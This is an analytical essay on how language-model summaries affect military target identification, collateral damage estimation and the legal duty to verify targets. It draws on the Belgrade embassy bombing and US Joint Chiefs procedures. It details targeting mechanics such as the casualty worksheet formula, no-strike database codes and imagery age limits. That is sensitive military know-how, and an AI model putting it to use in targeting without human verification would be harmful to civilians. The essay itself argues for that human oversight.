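Finally, somebody has to look at the building again. More footage of trucks at night would add little, so the reviewer should ask for an observation that would differ between a depot and a fruit warehouse, such as who collects the crates at dawn or whether the brigade's radios transmit from the site. It helps to use a kind of intelligence that isn't already in the folder, because overhead images can't show the inside of a building and an intercepted conversation shows only what the speaker believes. If greengrocers' vans turn up at five in the morning, the nomination fails. If nobody can look, Building 14 stays unidentified. The check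 has shown that nobody has observed ammunition there since January 2023, though it hasn't proved that the building holds fruit.

### What a summary tends to lose

The reviewer would have found both faults sooner if the paragraph had met the standards for a human analyst's work. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, contains nine rules of tradecraft. For identification, the most important ones require an analyst to:

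- describe how good the sources are, including their access, possible motives and age
- explain how uncertain a judgment is, and why
- keep facts apart from assumptions and conclusions
- assess plausible alternative explanations
- acknowledge significant information that points the other way.

The directive also separates *likelihood*, which is about the building, from *confidence*, which is about the evidence, and bars analysts from putting both in one sentence. The model had three reports on Building 14 and described its current use with an unqualified "is". A compliant entry based on the same reports might read: "The brigade stored rockets here in January 2023. It is unlikely to be storing them here now. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one old eyewitness report and ambiguous footage." "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45% on ODNI's scale, which includes the estimate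 of 24%.

There seems to be no published study that scores models' summaries against these rules. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study of science summaries by Peters and Chin-Yee, in which models overstated conclusions much more often than human experts did. Models usually meet the directive's requirements for clear language and a main message at the top. Information about source quality is probably the easiest to lose, because it is often in a header or an endnote, outside the sentence that the model condenses. Statements of confidence are also easily lost, since a writer who has to shorten an entry to one line tends to keep the judgment and cut the sentence about how weak it is. Alternative explanations may be missing from the reports themselves. If no report had mentioned fruit crates, a faithful summary wouldn't have mentioned them either, and somebody would have had to think of the market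 as an explanation.

Human analysts break these rules too. A paper from the National Intelligence University describes the directive as hard to put into practice, because it did not define confidence levels and agencies applied the term inconsistently. The directive now requires annual training. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote the standard book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, wrote that people tend to either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain reliability. Leaving the word "possibly" out of a summary makes full acceptance easier.

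Two practical problems remain even when analysts follow the rules. First, intelligence and operations staff use different vocabularies, so an officer may take "likely" to mean reasonable certainty when it can mean odds barely better than even. Second, ODNI lets agencies issue a report without full sourcing in a crisis, or for time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The strike may have happened by then. A nomination without citations may therefore follow the rules even though a reviewer can't trace it to its sources.

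### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Wrong and outdated records caused disasters before AI had any part in targeting. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 yards away. Zakaria (1999), who covered the congressional hearing, reported that the directorate was the only target the CIA nominated in the 11-week campaign.

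The CIA had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but still had to find its position. Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015) reproduces the explanation American officials gave the Chinese government that June. An intelligence officer in Washington worked out the position with land-navigation techniques the military teaches for locating distant points. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later told Congress that nobody should use these techniques for aerial targeting.

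None of the three maps involved showed the directorate or had the embassy in the right place. The US government's 1997 map put the embassy at its former site in Old Belgrade and showed an unidentified building at its real site in New Belgrade. A 1996 commercial map did not show the embassy at either site, and a 1989 map predated its move. In USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, three days after the bombing, officials acknowledged that the intelligence databases were also out of date.

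The check used on Building 14 would have found several problems. The claim that the directorate stood at those coordinates rested on an estimate made on a map, and nobody had observed the directorate there. Consulting several databases added no support, because none had the embassy's new address. There was also contrary evidence. The Independent reported that up-to-date maps, which the military planners had not consulted, later turned up at the CIA. According to the New York Times, the CIA's inspector general found that an analyst had raised concerns and nobody had heeded them. The same problem may have recurred in 2026, when planners of the Minab strike apparently never saw an analyst's note about the school there.

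The Americans told China that the embassy's location "was not a question that anyone would have asked", because the target had nothing to do with the embassy. This is probably the most useful line in the record for a reviewer, because the staff needed to ask what stood at the coordinates they had chosen, as well as where the directorate was. A nomination can accurately describe a lawful target and still give the coordinates of a different building.

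The CIA knew about the weakness. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that two months before the bombing Tenet had issued a secret paper urging the agencies to keep databases ready for everyday military use rather than wait for a crisis to update them. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, attributed the strike to a series of errors and took ultimate responsibility for the intelligence side. He also told the committee that no single organisation or individual had caused it, according to USINFO's *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*. Many Chinese officials suspected that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose.

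The 2016 target development standards have more safeguards, but they don't rule out a repeat. In routine planning, staff recheck the graphics in a target folder every five years, so a move like the embassy's could easily happen between checks. In a crisis, staff must recheck the graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin. Aftergood also notes that the standards do not govern the CIA's own lethal operations.

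A language model working only from those maps and databases would probably have produced the same wrong coordinates. If it had also had the CIA's newer maps and been asked to list every conflict among its sources, it might have prevented the strike.

### Models as checkers

A model can search a folder for conflicts in minutes, a dull task that people do badly when they are tired. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the National Security Agency's research journal The Next Wave, provides the best public evidence of how well models do this. It describes two prototypes.

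One system classified government documents line by line under written rules. It split each document into units, each holding one distinct piece of information, then retrieved the relevant rules for each unit and cited the ones it relied on. This is close to splitting a nomination into claims and tracing each one. The system depended heavily on retrieval, because a poor match could undermine every later step.

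The other prototype answered questions about a large set of documents. It did well when one document held the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver, but struggled when it had to combine many documents. If one report linked person A to person B, and another linked B to person C, the model could miss the link between A and C when the two reports reached it in separate batches. A reviewer most needs help with this kind of problem, such as finding a conflict between the fourth report in a target folder and the thirty-first.

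The journal also describes a way to catch unsupported statements. Software extracts the assertions from the source documents and the generated text, then compares them. To catch omissions, it would have to list the assertions that are in the sources but missing from the summary. For Building 14, that list would include the slatted crates, but the list for a folder of forty reports would be very long, and somebody would still have to decide which items mattered.

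In another experiment in the journal, researchers had two models, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, compare pairs of summaries written for 120 questions. Both models strongly favoured whichever summary came first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same summary won twice. On that rule, GPT-4o preferred summaries based on a search by meaning 56 times and those based on a keyword search 22 times, and had no consistent preference in the other 42 cases. Anyone who asks a model which of two conflicting reports is more credible should therefore ask again with the order reversed.

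These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are almost certainly better. But the journal gives no figure for how often a model catches contradictions or outdated records, and none seems to have been published elsewhere for intelligence files. A force could measure its own rate by testing a model on folders that contain planted contradictions.

An imperfect checker could still help a good deal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations contain a hidden conflict, and the checker finds 40 of them without raising any false alarms. Ten conflicts remain among the other 960 nominations, so the rate there falls from 5% to about 1%. The reviewer can confirm each warning by opening two documents, but confirming that a nomination with no warning is sound is much harder, because the reviewer has to do the whole check by hand. Warnings are therefore useful however many conflicts the checker misses, provided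 not too many of them are false. How far the reviewer can rely on the absence of a warning depends on the checker's measured catch rate. That rate may be lower if the same model wrote the summary, since a model that treated the slatted crates as unimportant once may do so again.

### Can a generated summary be a positive identification?

One argument that a language model can't meet the standard is that the Joint Chiefs' method definition of PID requires observation, and a model that condenses reports observes nothing. If the fruit wholesaler moved into Building 14 last year and no report recorded it, the model would write the same paragraph. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer who favours more AI in targeting, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that off-the-shelf language models predict words without understanding doctrine. In doctrine, for example, to "destroy" a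 target means to damage it physically and put it out of action for the rest of the mission. Crifasi also calls it a "legal showstopper" when a system cannot justify its output, although he is writing about two other kinds of software there. A language model can always produce a justification, but that justification is also generated text.

Universities have reached a similar position on evidence. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation and Writing Guidance for Generative AI Use in Academic Work* rules out generated text as a source and requires students to verify it and cite the real sources. The reason for the rule also applies to air strikes, though they are very different from essays.

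The opposing argument is that identification has nearly always rested on written assessments. A commander reads a staff officer's brief, which condenses an analyst's report, which may rely on a translation of an intercepted call. Perhaps only the person who intercepted the call observed anything directly. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepted in its 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I that those who decide on attacks depend on information from others and can't be expected to know the target personally. On this view, a model that cites its sources is one more link in the chain, and possibly a more careful one than an exhausted captain. Intelligence agencies already plan for such material. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard on open-source intelligence that covers citing AI services, as MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* and Federal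 News Network reported.

The second argument is right about how commanders work, but it proves less than it seems to. PID is a conclusion that a responsible person reaches from evidence. Documents only bring that person the evidence, so a human analyst's report isn't PID either. The Red Cross commentary also requires "a serious check" of the information's accuracy, and a check of a human assessment can include questioning the person who wrote it. The 2016 standards require every target on a list to have an author's name and contact details. An analyst can explain that she called Building 14 a depot because she has studied this brigade for six years and it always uses halls of that shape. Her expertise adds to the evidence in the reports. A model may also find a real pattern, but a reviewer has to confirm it in the underlying data, because the model's explanation may not describe how it reached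 its answer.

A practical test is to delete the model's text and ask whether the remaining evidence would still make a reasonable officer certain. If it would, the PID rests on that evidence and the model only saved time. Otherwise, the nomination depends on something nobody can trace. The nomination of Building 14 fails this test because the only remaining evidence is one man's visit in January 2023 and some crates that probably held fruit.

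The test is harder to apply to some of the model's tasks than to others. When a model summarises reports, the reviewer can still read the originals in the folder. Answers to questions are harder to check, particularly negative ones. If an analyst asks whether any report mentions civilians at Building 14 and the model answers no, the reviewer has no document to open, and the answer depends on whether the search covered everything. The reviewer has to repeat the search or treat the question as unanswered.

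When a model ranks an existing list of targets, the people who developed and validated each target have already identified it, and their evidence doesn't depend on the ranking. But if the model moves a long-neglected target above the cut line, staff should check again how old its evidence is before anyone schedules a strike.

When a model proposes a new target, there is no earlier identification, so the staff have to treat the proposal as a lead, like an anonymous tip, and build the case themselves. Suppose a model searches a year of image detections and flags an unlisted barn as visited by military trucks on forty nights. If an analyst checks the footage and confirms that military trucks visited that barn, those observations could support PID, regardless of the model's role in finding them. If the footage shows farm trucks, or the detections came from two different barns, the staff have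 no basis for a nomination.

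## Estimating harm to civilians from inputs a model supplied

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) forecasts the civilian harm from an attack. Its numbers depend heavily on labels such as "school" or "warehouse", which the analyst may take from a report that a language model condensed. CDE's numbered levels, reference tables and worksheet still make it look more objective than identification.

### Which rules apply

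The fullest public account of the US method is Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction 3160.01B, issued in December 2015. It is no longer current, as a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) for the five-day course that qualifies collateral damage estimation analysts cites version E, dated 31 July 2024. No version after the 2015 one seems to be public, and the Joint Chiefs' online list of instructions does not include 3160.01.

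The one later change the Pentagon has disclosed is that version C dropped the casualty threshold described below. Everything else here follows the 2015 text, so a reviewer with access to version E should check each point against that version.

### Five questions and five levels

The method rests on five questions that staff must answer before any attack:

1. Has anyone established positive identification (PID) of the target?
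2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does the decision need to go to a higher level of command?

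To answer the second question, the analyst draws a *collateral hazard area*, which extends a set distance from the target's outline or from the point of aim, and searches it for *collateral objects*, meaning civilian buildings, vehicles and other things that do not support the enemy's forces. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves up a level.

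The first of the five levels uses the largest hazard area. Levels 2 to 4 are mostly about weapons, and each ties the attack to a more specific plan, which usually shrinks the area. If civilian objects are still inside the area after Level 4, the analyst counts people at Level 5, the only level that can end in a final estimate of "high". Some targets go to Level 5 whatever surrounds them, including those that serve both military and civilian purposes.

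The Joint Chiefs call Level 1 the most important and complex step. Analysts first confirm that someone else has established PID, and the process stops if nobody has. They also list the civilian objects that the later levels measure distances to. If an analyst wrongly leaves a school off that list, the later levels are not designed to add it back. As a safeguard, analysts may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building without a roof.

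### The no-strike list

The no-strike list is one source for that search. Each regional command keeps its own list, which its commander approves. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff combined the rules for the list and for CDE, which had been in two documents, into a single instruction.

Staff start the list by querying the Modernized Integrated Database, which gives every facility a category code for its function. They pull the records whose codes mark a protected function. Codes beginning 496 are civilian schools, for example, and those beginning 434 are medical facilities. Other core codes cover embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets and food stores belong to a second, less sensitive category, which a command may or may not add. They are still civilian objects when the command leaves them off, so a building's absence from the list is not evidence that it is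 military.

Because the query searches by code, it will miss a school miscoded as a barracks. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to look for wrong codes, mismatched names and places with two identification numbers. But the list will still be wrong if its records are out of date. A list built from the 1999 databases would have protected the Chinese embassy's old address in Belgrade instead of its current one.

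The Joint Chiefs tell commands to expect information for the no-strike list by fax, phone and e-mail from allies, civilian agencies and other interested parties. A staff might well use a language model to sort these messages, and the model could miss a clinic mentioned far down in an aid group's message, or merge two clinics whose names look alike when transliterated. A command may add a place to the list before anyone has verified it, and the Joint Chiefs consider this prudent if the place is at risk. A model's suggestion that a building is a clinic therefore needs much less checking than its suggestion that a clinic has become a command post.

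Under the rules, removing a place is harder. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can change its status, and the staff must record the date and the reason. They then give the building a second record with a "hostile" code. If it shows no sign of returning to its old function within 12 months, the command should ask for the protected record to be removed from the database, although analysts keep the place under review. This makes sense for a school that soldiers have taken over, but if the command was mistaken about the takeover, a year without reports of lessons can lead to the removal of the main record that the building was a school.

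Staff must also compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever any of them changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before attacking. These checks can find a building that is on both the no-strike list and a target list, but not a civilian building that everyone has recorded as military.

### Counting people

At Level 5, the analyst fills in a line of the worksheet for each civilian building that the attack would affect:

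*casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is the estimated share of the people there who will become casualties, and is always 1 or 0.25. The density comes from a regional table with a row for each kind of building and separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables, but a command can replace a figure using better local information about when people come and go, known as *pattern of life*. The analyst adds up the lines, adds any people the enemy is using as human shields without their consent, and rounds up the total.

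Under the 2015 text, the analyst then compared the total with the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, a number in the rules of engagement. If the total was no higher than the cutoff, the estimate was "low". If it was higher, the Secretary of Defense or the President had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that authority. Adams (2017) complained that such a decision could take days when operators had only minutes.

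Historically, the cutoff was mainly a rule about who decides whether to strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that it grew out of a missed chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, on the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A military lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians. Commanders then wanted to agree on a number in advance. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. When Gersten later needed a cutoff of 15 for strikes on Islamic State, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, who always left the decision to him.

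The Pentagon stopped using the cutoff in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, citing strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. Gersten's account suggests that the cutoff did little to restrain strikes, but it did at least require someone to make a phone call. It is unclear whether version E restored it or what now determines who must approve a strike.

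### One wrong label

Suppose a single-storey hall of 1,000 square metres (about 10,764 square feet) stands next to the fictional missile-truck workshop. The hall lies entirely within the hazard area, the casualty factor is 1, and the cutoff is 10. The density table in the released instruction is blank, so this example uses invented densities of 0.46 people per 1,000 square feet for storage and 23.2 for a school in session.

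| Label on the hall | People counted by day | Result with a cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Military store | 0 | Low |
| Civilian storage | 5 | Low |
| School in session | 250 | High |

One word changes the estimate fiftyfold and determines whether the local commander can still make the decision. The first row has a zero because a building that supports the enemy's forces isn't a collateral object. The Joint Chiefs class incidental harm to such places as "additional damage", which does not go on the worksheet.

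There seems to be no public account of a language model filling in this worksheet. But analysts take the labels from target folders and intelligence reports, where models already work, and a model could supply or corrupt several of them:

| Input | Possible error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the hall | The model repeats "storage" from an old entry, although a school has moved in | 5 people instead of 250 |
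| Occupants and their hours | The model omits a report that displaced families sleep in the school | The night estimate is close to zero |
| No-strike status | The model confuses the school with a closed one of the same name | Staff take the school off the list |
| Changes in the area | The model answers that no report mentions any | Staff may rely on older images |

The error about hours could do the most damage. If the daytime count exceeds the cutoff and the night count doesn't, the 2015 text lets the analyst record a low estimate with the restriction "Night attack only". Here, that would mean attacking while the families are asleep in the building.

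The last row limits the age of images. Commands should not normally use images more than 90 days old for an estimate, but the force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among nearby civilian objects. A school could easily open within six months, and when a model reports no sign of change, reviewers find that kind of answer the hardest to check.

The worksheet also has no place to record doubt about a label. The density table has no row for a building of unknown function, so an analyst who thinks the hall is 90% likely to be storage and 10% likely to be a school will probably enter "storage" and get an estimate of 5. The average over the two possibilities is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 250, or 29.5. Even a 2% chance that the hall is a school would raise the average to about 10, the cutoff. The method doesn't require an average, and commanders might not find one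 very helpful, since the real number will be near 5 or near 250. But a reviewer can ask which labels were uncertain and what the estimate would be under the next most likely label.

People supplied poor inputs long before language models did. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures, which gave their models a built-in bias. A commander can allow for an old census because its weakness is known, but a language model's mistake about a single hall is much harder to anticipate.

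### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn analysts and commanders not to treat the method's values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and they list the quality of the intelligence among the reasons why results may differ from the estimate. They call estimates "perishable" and do not want anyone to present a Level 5 figure as a precise casualty count. They describe the quick verbal estimates that troops and aircrew make for fleeting targets as a "degraded mode" of the method.

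The method does not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence staff can't predict, and it does not account for secondary explosions, such as when a strike sets off stored munitions. On 17 March 2017, a US strike on two snipers in a building in west Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. According to the Pentagon, the strike detonated explosives that Islamic State had planted there. The snipers had been correctly identified, but bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

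It is hard to say how accurate the estimates usually are. The data on weapons' effects come from tests, combat observations and computer models, and the Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method using analysis of strikes. The count of people has been checked much less. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 both called for checking the tools against actual results. Larry Lewis of CNA, who worked on both studies, has seen differences between predicted and actual harm. The Pentagon answered that so many things affect civilian casualties that isolating one tool's contribution is generally impractical. That is a fair point about whether a tool saves lives, but it does not explain why nobody could compare predicted with actual deaths for a sample of strikes. Without that comparison,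 we can't tell whether labels from a model make the estimates better or worse.

### People inside the target

All the errors so far concern the neighbours. A worse one is possible if the target itself is not what the folder describes.

At Level 1, the analyst asks whether the target provides both military and civilian goods or services, and whether civilians staff or operate it. If either answer is yes, the target is *dual-use*. It then goes on the first line of the Level 5 worksheet, and the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence is more specific. If both answers are no, the target does not go on the worksheet. The remaining lines are for civilian objects around the target, with additions for human shields and hazards such as toxic releases.

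This is reasonable when the identification is right, because soldiers in a military workshop are lawful targets. But suppose a furniture maker with 40 employees took over the workshop five years ago, and the folder still describes soldiers repairing missile trucks. The analyst answers no to both questions. If the hall next door is also gone, and the hazard area contains no other civilian objects or hazards, the target is rated "low" at Level 1, the method's most reassuring result, even though the attack could kill 40 civilians.

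The method's wording does not require this. Its second question covers civilians anywhere within range of the weapon's effects, including inside the target, so an analyst who knew about the furniture makers would raise them. But the analyst learns about the building from the same folder that misidentified it. Oddly, under the dual-use question, the analyst would count civilian mechanics repairing launchers if the folder correctly described them, but would miss the furniture makers because the folder describes them as soldiers.

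A low estimate is therefore no evidence that the identification is right. In this example, the estimate is low whether soldiers or furniture makers are in the shed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the shed is military don't change. A reviewer should be wary of a brief that lists "PID confirmed" and "CDE low" as separate reassurances, because the second assumes the first. The Joint Chiefs treat a refined casualty estimate as valid only if staff maintain PID. In a footnote to the first of the five questions, they add that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which is the cause the estimation method is least informative about.

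A simple remedy would be to run the estimate a second time as if the target were civilian. The 2015 instruction does not require this, but it would take little extra work because the worksheet already has a line for people inside a target. For the workshop, the second figure would be about 40. The commander would then know how many lives depend on the identification, though the figure wouldn't help anyone decide what the building is.

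### From an estimate to a judgement of proportionality

The estimate's main legal purpose is to help the commander judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive "in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander weighs the casualty figure against the target's expected military value.

Expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so they cannot be weighed by arithmetic alone. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes the judgement as highly subjective because it compares dissimilar things that are themselves hard to measure. Five expected civilian casualties might be acceptable in a strike on the only workshop that can repair an enemy's launchers, but excessive if the enemy has seven such workshops. No treaty sets how many casualties a given military advantage justifies,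 and two reasonable commanders could disagree about the same case. The casualty figure also omits damage to civilian property, which the law covers, and the harm a clinic's destruction does to patients who were not there during the strike.

The old cutoff did not mark the line between lawful and unlawful attacks either. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Defense Daily that a cutoff of zero went far beyond what international law demands, because an attack can be lawful even when civilian deaths are nearly certain. Conversely, an attack expected to kill three people could fall under a cutoff of 10 and still be unlawful if it would achieve almost nothing. The Joint Chiefs expect commanders to weigh the estimate alongside the mission's objectives, the risk to friendly forces and the law of war itself.

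A commander has to decide what the military advantage is worth, weigh it against the expected harm to civilians, and take responsibility for that judgement. A language model's statement that the harm is "not excessive" does not replace it. A reviewer should look for a record of the commander's reasons, including which figure they relied on and how old it was.

Even a careful judgement of proportionality depends on the target being a military objective. If the shed is a furniture factory, the law forbids targeting it, even on a night when it is empty and an accurate estimate of casualties would be zero.

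## Deciding what further verification was feasible

If an air force bombed the furniture factory in the sincere belief that soldiers repair missile trucks there, the deaths would not by themselves prove that it broke the law. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, distinguishes negligence, for which the attacking state is responsible, from a mistake made despite every feasible precaution. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, also warns against inferring a violation from destroyed housing alone, because the obligations depend on context. A reviewer therefore has to find out which further checks the attacker could have made.

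### Article 57, duty by duty

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take. The wording quoted here is from the ICRC's printed edition of the treaty, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*.

The article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Quéguiner, who was an ICRC legal adviser, thinks this duty is binding on its own, because "military operations" include manoeuvres and deployments before any fighting, while most of the later duties apply only to attacks. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, part of an online guide to cyber law, adds that greater risk to civilians generally calls for more care.

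The second duty requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. An attacker in doubt must get more information before attacking, and must update old information if time has passed since the planning, but Quéguiner stresses that this does not guarantee a correct result. He criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied partly on tracing satellite phones, since finding a phone does not necessarily find its owner.

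In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that the duty to verify covers every stage where an error can occur. With decision-support software, those stages include choosing the classification method, choosing the features it looks for, and locating the target afterwards. Otherwise, Wolf argues, an attacker could carefully establish that one factory is military and then lawfully bomb a similar one because it was careless in identifying the target.

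Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. For example, in the Second World War the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries when the workers were away. Such timing also helps when the identification is uncertain, because a strike on the empty shed would spare furniture makers as well as any civilians nearby, but only if somebody has checked that nobody sleeps there.

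The article repeats the ban on attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC (2020) describes this ban as absolute, regardless of what is feasible, so lack of time is no defence for violating it.

Finally, an attack must stop if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, has special protection or would cause excessive civilian harm. This duty applies to aircrew as well as planners. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to inspect the convoy. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attack. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the doubts should have arisen before the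 first bombs fell.

A language model can interfere with this duty without anyone noticing. Suppose a report of lorries carrying wardrobes out of the shed arrives six hours after the commander approves the strike, and the model omits it from its summary of the overnight reports. Nothing has "become apparent" to the crew, so the failure is one of verification, and the reviewer should look at how the staff arranged for new information to reach someone who could stop the attack.

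Article 57 also requires attackers to give effective advance warning where circumstances permit and, when several objectives offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

### Custom and section 5.5.3 of the Manual

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so for Gaza and Iran it matters which of these duties are also customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) found in *Precautions in Attack*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, that the duty to take constant care and feasible precautions against incidental harm binds states in both international and internal wars. The study covers more specific duties, including verification and cancellation, in separate rules that spell out what this general duty requires. Wolf is slightly more cautious and calls the verification duty "likely" custom in both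 kinds of war. The question is nearly settled in practice for American forces, because the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions to verify a target.

The 2023 revision that introduced the presumption of civilian status also added section 5.5.3, on verification. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* reproduces its examples of feasible checks:

- reviewing how accurate and reliable the supporting information is
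- comparing the location with no-strike and sensitive-site lists
- reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, and whenever new information or changed circumstances warrant it
- gathering more information, for instance by looking at the target with reconnaissance aircraft
- confirming during the attack that the object about to be hit is the intended one
- sending a message that provokes a revealing reaction, such as ordering a ship to stop.

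These are only examples, so skipping one is not automatically a violation. But nobody did the third for the workshop in nine years, and a force would need a good explanation for that.

Elsewhere the Manual requires "feasible precautions" where the Protocol requires "all feasible precautions". Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Richard Durbin objected in early 2023 that omitting "all" dangerously lowers the standard, and the revision did not restore it. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, uses "all feasible" in his Articles of War commentary and suggests adding that forces should use the best means of verification available in the circumstances. A reviewer can reasonably apply his version. If a useful check was practicable and would have taken little time or effort, it is hard to see why the commander should have been allowed to skip it.

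When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense emphasised that the law does not prevent commanders from acting at the "speed of relevance". Boothby welcomes this phrase because some threats arrive faster than people can deliberate. He provisionally thinks that in such cases the duty of good faith extends to those who buy, test, install and monitor the automated systems. On that view, a procurement office that ignored a bad test result could share responsibility for a hurried officer's mistake.

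### What makes a check feasible

The Manual adopts the usual definition of "feasible", which is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs. When Britain signed the Protocol, its definition mentioned only circumstances relevant to the success of military operations, which seemed to let an attacker put its own interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol.

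Wolf turns the definition into a comparison in which a check is feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost. The cost may be delay, staff time, danger to troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. He does not give a formula for the benefit, but a rough one is

*chance that the identification is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × civilians who would otherwise die*

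Suppose there is a 10% chance that 40 furniture makers now occupy the workshop, a strike would kill them all, and an hour spent reading the original reports would reveal half of such mistakes. That hour would save an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 lives. If the chance of error were 0.1%, it would save 0.02. The inputs would be guesses, and no court would apply this calculation, but it shows why an hour's reading can be an obvious duty in one case and debatable in another.

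The cost side varies more. The table compares the workshop with a missile launcher that has just driven out of it.

| Factor | Workshop, planned for three weeks | Launcher, gone in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staff can read the original reports and question their authors | Staff can put one or two questions to whoever is watching |
| Access to information | An ally can be asked for the report behind its summary | Only information already in the system is of use |
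| Sensors | Drones can return at different hours, and listening posts can search for radio traffic | The crew has whichever sensor is already on the truck |
| Risk to forces | Commanders can choose a safer day or aircraft for a closer look | A low pass may expose the crew, and waiting may let the launcher fire |

Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis for targets that appear suddenly, based on criteria that the force sets in advance, but insists that it leave room for practical precautions. Much of the work can therefore be done before the truck appears. Staff can decide what distinguishes a launcher from a fuel tanker and which camera angle would show it. They can also decide that a model's statement will count towards identifying a fleeting target only if someone can confirm it from the live picture.

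An attacker who cannot feasibly check further is excused from doing so, but must still be certain enough to justify the attack. Quéguiner holds that a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military. If the crew cannot get beyond suspicion in ten minutes, it has to let the truck go. An officer who writes "no further verification feasible" has explained why the evidence is limited, but must still show that it was sufficient.

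### Known error rates

The ICRC treats decision-support systems as aids to human judgement. A 2024 post on its law blog is subtitled "Supporting Humans, Not Replacing Them", and Wolf lists the ICRC's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General among the publications that stress verification when forces use such systems. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* focuses on how such systems shape plans and forecasts of harm "upstream", well before anyone authorises force. This fits Wolf's argument that precautions must begin with the choice of tool, but it leaves open how much extra checking a fallible tool requires.

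Wolf provides the best argument that a force must check its tool's nominations based on old records more closely once tests show that one in ten of them is wrong. A measure that halves the errors removes ten mistakes per hundred nominations if two in ten are wrong, but only half a mistake if one in a hundred is wrong, and the measure's military disadvantages may outweigh that smaller benefit. The known error rate therefore helps determine what is feasible. Boothby holds that the legal duty includes known remedies for cognitive bias, and this seems to apply equally to a measured software error.

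Bruun and Bo (2025) take a compatible view of biased systems in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*. They warn that bias can be subtler than policy debates suggest, and that leaving it unaddressed may affect compliance with the duty of precautions in particular.

A military lawyer could reply that every source makes mistakes and that no rule sets an error rate that triggers extra checks. The Manual allows an attack despite some doubt, and for Michael Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, the hard question is when uncertainty about a target's status rules out an attack. An average error rate from old records has little bearing on a shed for which the staff also have a fresh intercept. A practical objection is that if measuring errors creates duties, the force that tests its software most honestly takes on the most work.

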